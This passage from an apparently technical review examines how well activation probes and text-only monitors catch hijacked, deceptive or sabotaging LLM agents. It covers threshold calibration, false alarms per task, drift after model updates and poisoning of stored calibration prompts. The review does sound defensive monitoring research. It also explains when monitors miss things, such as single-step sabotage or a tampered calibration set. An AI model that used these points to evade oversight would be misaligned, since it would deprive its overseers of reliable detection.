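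*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) shows the effect on real data. It reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 and a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks. If 2% of runs are attacks, the detector's precision is 0.076, or 12.2 false alarms for every attack it catches. If 0.1% are attacks, precision falls to 0.004. Precision also depends on the mix of harmless runs. With attacks at 2%, it is 0.117 when all the harmless runs are ordinary and 0.039 when they all resemble attacks. Precision measured on ordinary runs could therefore be three times too high for a deployment full of harmless runs that resemble attacks.

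### Four benchmarks with fixed alarm budgets

Gao's audit tested whether activation monitors with good AUROCs would work as alarms. Gao chose each monitor's threshold on a calibration set to keep the false-alarm rate within 5% or 10%, then scored the monitor on separate test data. Gao names three ways this can fail. There may be too few negative examples to set a threshold, the monitor's scores may not separate the classes at the strict thresholds these limits require, or a threshold that suits the calibration data may be wrong for the test data.

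Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the highest of m negative scores and flags only what scores above it. The true false-positive rate exceeds 5% only if all m scores came from the lower 95% of the distribution, which has probability 0.95^m. This probability falls below 5% when m reaches 59, so 59 negative examples give 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is at most 5%. For the same confidence, a 10% limit requires 29 negatives, a 1% limit 299, and a 0.1% limit 2,995. The examples must be independent, so ten attempts at one task count as one example.

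The benchmarks have different targets. On Models Under Pressure, which comes from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), the monitor detects high-stakes inputs. On LASR, it predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request. On AgentDojo, the source of the malicious tool results described earlier, it predicts whether a Qwen2.5-7B agent will carry out the planted instruction. On ST-WebAgentBench, it predicts whether a browser agent will fail its task. The table shows false-positive and detection rates on the test data. The joint monitors combine activations with features of the text.

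| Benchmark and monitor | AUROC | 5% budget: false positives, detection | 10% budget: false positives, detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, joint | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
| LASR, joint | 0.935 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| AgentDojo, joint | 0.799 | 0%, 3% | 20.0%, 58% |
| AgentDojo, mean activation | 0.922 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 11% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, joint | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

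None of the monitors met Gao's standard of at least 80% detection at both budgets. They failed for different reasons, several of them unrelated to overlap.

ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 independent negatives for calibration, too few for either budget, so the monitor never raised an alarm. A careless report could have presented this as a false-positive rate of zero. The result gives no evidence about whether the classes overlap.

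AgentDojo's thresholds, set for a 10% false-positive rate, failed because the calibration and test cases differed. The monitor that read only last-token activations flagged 14 of 75 negative cases (18.7%), and the joint monitor flagged 15 (20.0%). If both sets had come from the same distribution, a rate as high as 18.7% would occur less than 0.2% of the time. Overlap between positive and negative scores can't explain this, because the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold depends only on the negative scores.

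On Models Under Pressure, much of the shortfall came from the small calibration set. With only 69 negatives, the 5% budget required setting the threshold at the highest negative score, which gives a false positive rate of 1.4% on average and gave 0.7% on the test data. If the scores for positives and negatives were normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.957 would correspond to a detection rate of 48% at 0.7% false positives and 78% at 5%. The monitor's 64% is better than its AUROC would suggest at 0.7%, but it is weak evidence of what the monitor could detect at a true 5%.

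The LASR result at the 5% budget is the best candidate for real overlap. The calibration set had 372 negatives, and removing the safety margin from the threshold raised the activation probe's detection rate only from 72% to 75%. But the overlap is in one probe's scores, and another probe reading the same activations might separate the classes better. Gao got a better result at the 10% budget by retraining the probe to rank well only at false-positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its detection rate rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. However, Gao had seen the test results before retraining the probe, and a similar attempt for the 5% budget reduced detection from 72% to 57%, so this is only a hint that the usual training objective wastes some of the signal.

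The most striking contrast in the audit is between an AUROC of 0.922 and a detection rate of zero across 38 positive cases. The AUROC is calculated over individual attempts and the detection rate over cases of ten attempts each, so Gao left this pair out of the audit's main plot. The monitor that averaged activations over the request also raised no false alarms, so its threshold may have been too strict for the test cases. With only 38 cases, the true detection rate could be as high as about 9%. The alarm was useless as configured, but we can't tell from these results how much of the fault lay in the activations.

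Pooled rates also hid differences between types of task. At the 5% budget, every hijacked case that the AgentDojo monitors caught involved the messaging tool Slack. The text-only monitor's false-positive rate was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on the Slack cases.

Gao acknowledges several limits of the audit. The thresholds for Models Under Pressure and LASR were set after earlier results on those benchmarks were known. On LASR, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the official training set, although results on the remaining 762 were similar. The other two evaluations followed plans fixed in advance, but both had fewer test cases than those plans required, and both used activations from a single layer of one 7-billion-parameter model. The benchmarks are not a random sample of monitoring tasks, so the audit can't show how often activation monitors fail in general.

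### False alarms over a whole task

An agent's monitor may check every step, while the cost of a false alarm falls on the task as a whole. If each of n steps has a false-positive rate p and the errors are independent, an honest task triggers at least one alarm with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each step has a 5% chance of a false alarm and steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task is 23% for five steps, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. Steps in one task usually resemble each other, which tends to lower this chance. For ten steps, it can range from 5%, if the same tasks trigger a false alarm at every step, to 50%, if no two false alarms fall in the same task. An operator therefore can't work out the rate per task from the rate per step alone and has to measure it on complete tasks.

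Keeping the false-alarm rate at 5% for a task of ten independent steps requires a rate of about 0.5% per step. For the clouds with s = 2, this lowers the detection rate for a single deceptive step from 64% to 28%. If all ten steps were deceptive and the errors were independent, the monitor would raise at least one alarm in 97% of such tasks. An agent that sabotages a task in one step is therefore much harder to catch than one that has to keep up a deception, even if the AUROC per step is the same.

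Gao's AgentDojo results were sensitive to how attempts were grouped. The audit treated all ten attempts at a case as one unit, as if a system might retry the task that often. When only the first attempt was used and the threshold was recalibrated for the 10% false-positive budget, the joint monitor's false-positive rate was 11.8% instead of 20.0%. Its detection rate ranged from 0 to 96% depending on which single attempt was used, partly because some attempts had very few positive cases.

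### Thresholds after a model update

Developers often replace their models and may keep using the same probe. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts and set their thresholds to flag 1% of benign ones. They then ran the same prompts through an updated version of the language model without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters, two of them also on a second data set, for a total of 18 comparisons.

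The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases and fell by more than half in one, while AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. The worst case was the update from the base version of Mistral-7B to its instruction-tuned version, where false positives rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while AUROC fell from 0.917 to 0.911. Detection rose from 40% to 79% because harmful prompts also scored higher. A later Mistral update nearly eliminated false positives but cut detection from 74% to 37%, again with almost no change in AUROC.

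AUROC misses these changes because it compares the new scores only with each other. Adding the same amount to every score keeps the ranking the same but pushes benign prompts over a fixed threshold. If benign scores are normally distributed, a rise of 1.3 standard deviations increases the false-positive rate from 1% to 15%. Real updates also changed the spread of the scores. A model that used only the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before and after the update predicted the change in false positives to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 comparisons (90%). A model that used only the shift in the mean did so in 73%.

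False positives at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons, a narrow majority. Eight of those ten were among the nine comparisons in the first group, which mainly covered updates from base models to instruction-tuned ones. The other two were among the nine in the second group, which mainly covered later updates of instruction-tuned models. The groups also differed in prompt format, so Shire and Kim don't attribute the difference in results to the kind of update. With thresholds set for 5% false positives, the rate doubled in only five of the 18 comparisons.

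The threshold can be repaired without new labels. Rescoring 1,000 stored benign prompts with the updated model and setting a new threshold brought the false-positive rate in the first group back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. In the worst case described above, detection at the new threshold was 35%, compared with 40% before the update, so nearly all of the damage came from the old threshold rather than from greater overlap. The stored prompts have to be protected, because a 1% threshold on 1,000 prompts is close to the tenth-highest score, and replacing ten of them with high-scoring harmful prompts cut detection to between 0.6% and 1.7%.

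### A text-only monitor as a yardstick

For text that a model has already written, nobody knows the true ceiling at any false positive rate, including 1%. A monitor that reads only the text is a practical substitute. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that Parrack and colleagues proposed in 2025 to value a probe by its black-to-white boost, which is how much better the same monitor does with the probe's scores than without them.

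A text-only monitor can also help diagnose a weak probe. Activations almost surely identify the text, so the best possible detector on activations does at least as well as any monitor on the same text. Suppose a text-only monitor catches 60% of deceptive responses at 1% false positives and a probe catches 40%. Apart from sampling error, the best possible detector on the exact activations would then catch at least 60%, so unavoidable overlap can't explain the probe's shortfall. The signal may still be in a form that no practical probe can use. If both the monitor and the probe do badly, the comparison doesn't show why.

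The boost measures something else, because a probe that is worse than the text-only monitor may still catch deceptive responses that the monitor misses. If the monitor has s = 2, the probe has s = 1, and their errors are independent within each class, then at 1% false positives the monitor alone catches 37% of deceptive responses and the probe alone catches 9%. The best combination of the two has a separation of √(2² + 1²) = 2.24 and catches 46%. The gain will usually be smaller if the probe mostly repeats the monitor's mistakes.

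Gao's joint monitors allow a similar comparison, although they were trained separately from the text-only monitors. At the 5% budget, adding activations raised detection from 38% to 64% on Models Under Pressure and from 61% to 72% on LASR. On AgentDojo it didn't help at either budget. The text-only monitor for Models Under Pressure used only word statistics, which probably made a large gain easier to achieve. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* notes that access to a model's internals has helped less than researchers hoped when the transcript is enough to determine the answer, so comparison with a capable text reader is a more demanding test.

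*Telling FIBS* used much stronger text-only monitors. On SHADE-Arena, its best probe and best text-only monitor had similar AUROCs, 0.987 and 0.977. But at a 1% false positive rate, the covariance probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage had begun than a monitor based on Kimi K3 did, across SHADE-Arena and a second benchmark. The text-only monitor was not given the agent's private reasoning or system prompt, so a monitor with the full text might have done better. The study also set each threshold on the same harmless steps it used to measure false positives, so its detection rates show how well the scores separate at low false positive rates, but not whether a threshold would hold up on new data, which is where Gao's AgentDojo monitors failed.

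The size of the text reader determines how much the comparison proves. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* reports that linear probes for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that its best probes matched classifiers based on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

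Operators can use both. Kramár and colleagues used the probe's result when its score was clearly high or low and sent the uncertain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This produced fewer errors than either classifier alone, though with wide error bars. A second classifier can also remove many of the false alarms that arise when the behaviour is rare. In the earlier example, the probe flagged 37 deceptive and 999 honest responses. A text-only monitor that catches 90% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones would reduce these to about 33 and 50, if its errors were independent of the probe's. The 63 deceptive responses the probe missed would still get through.
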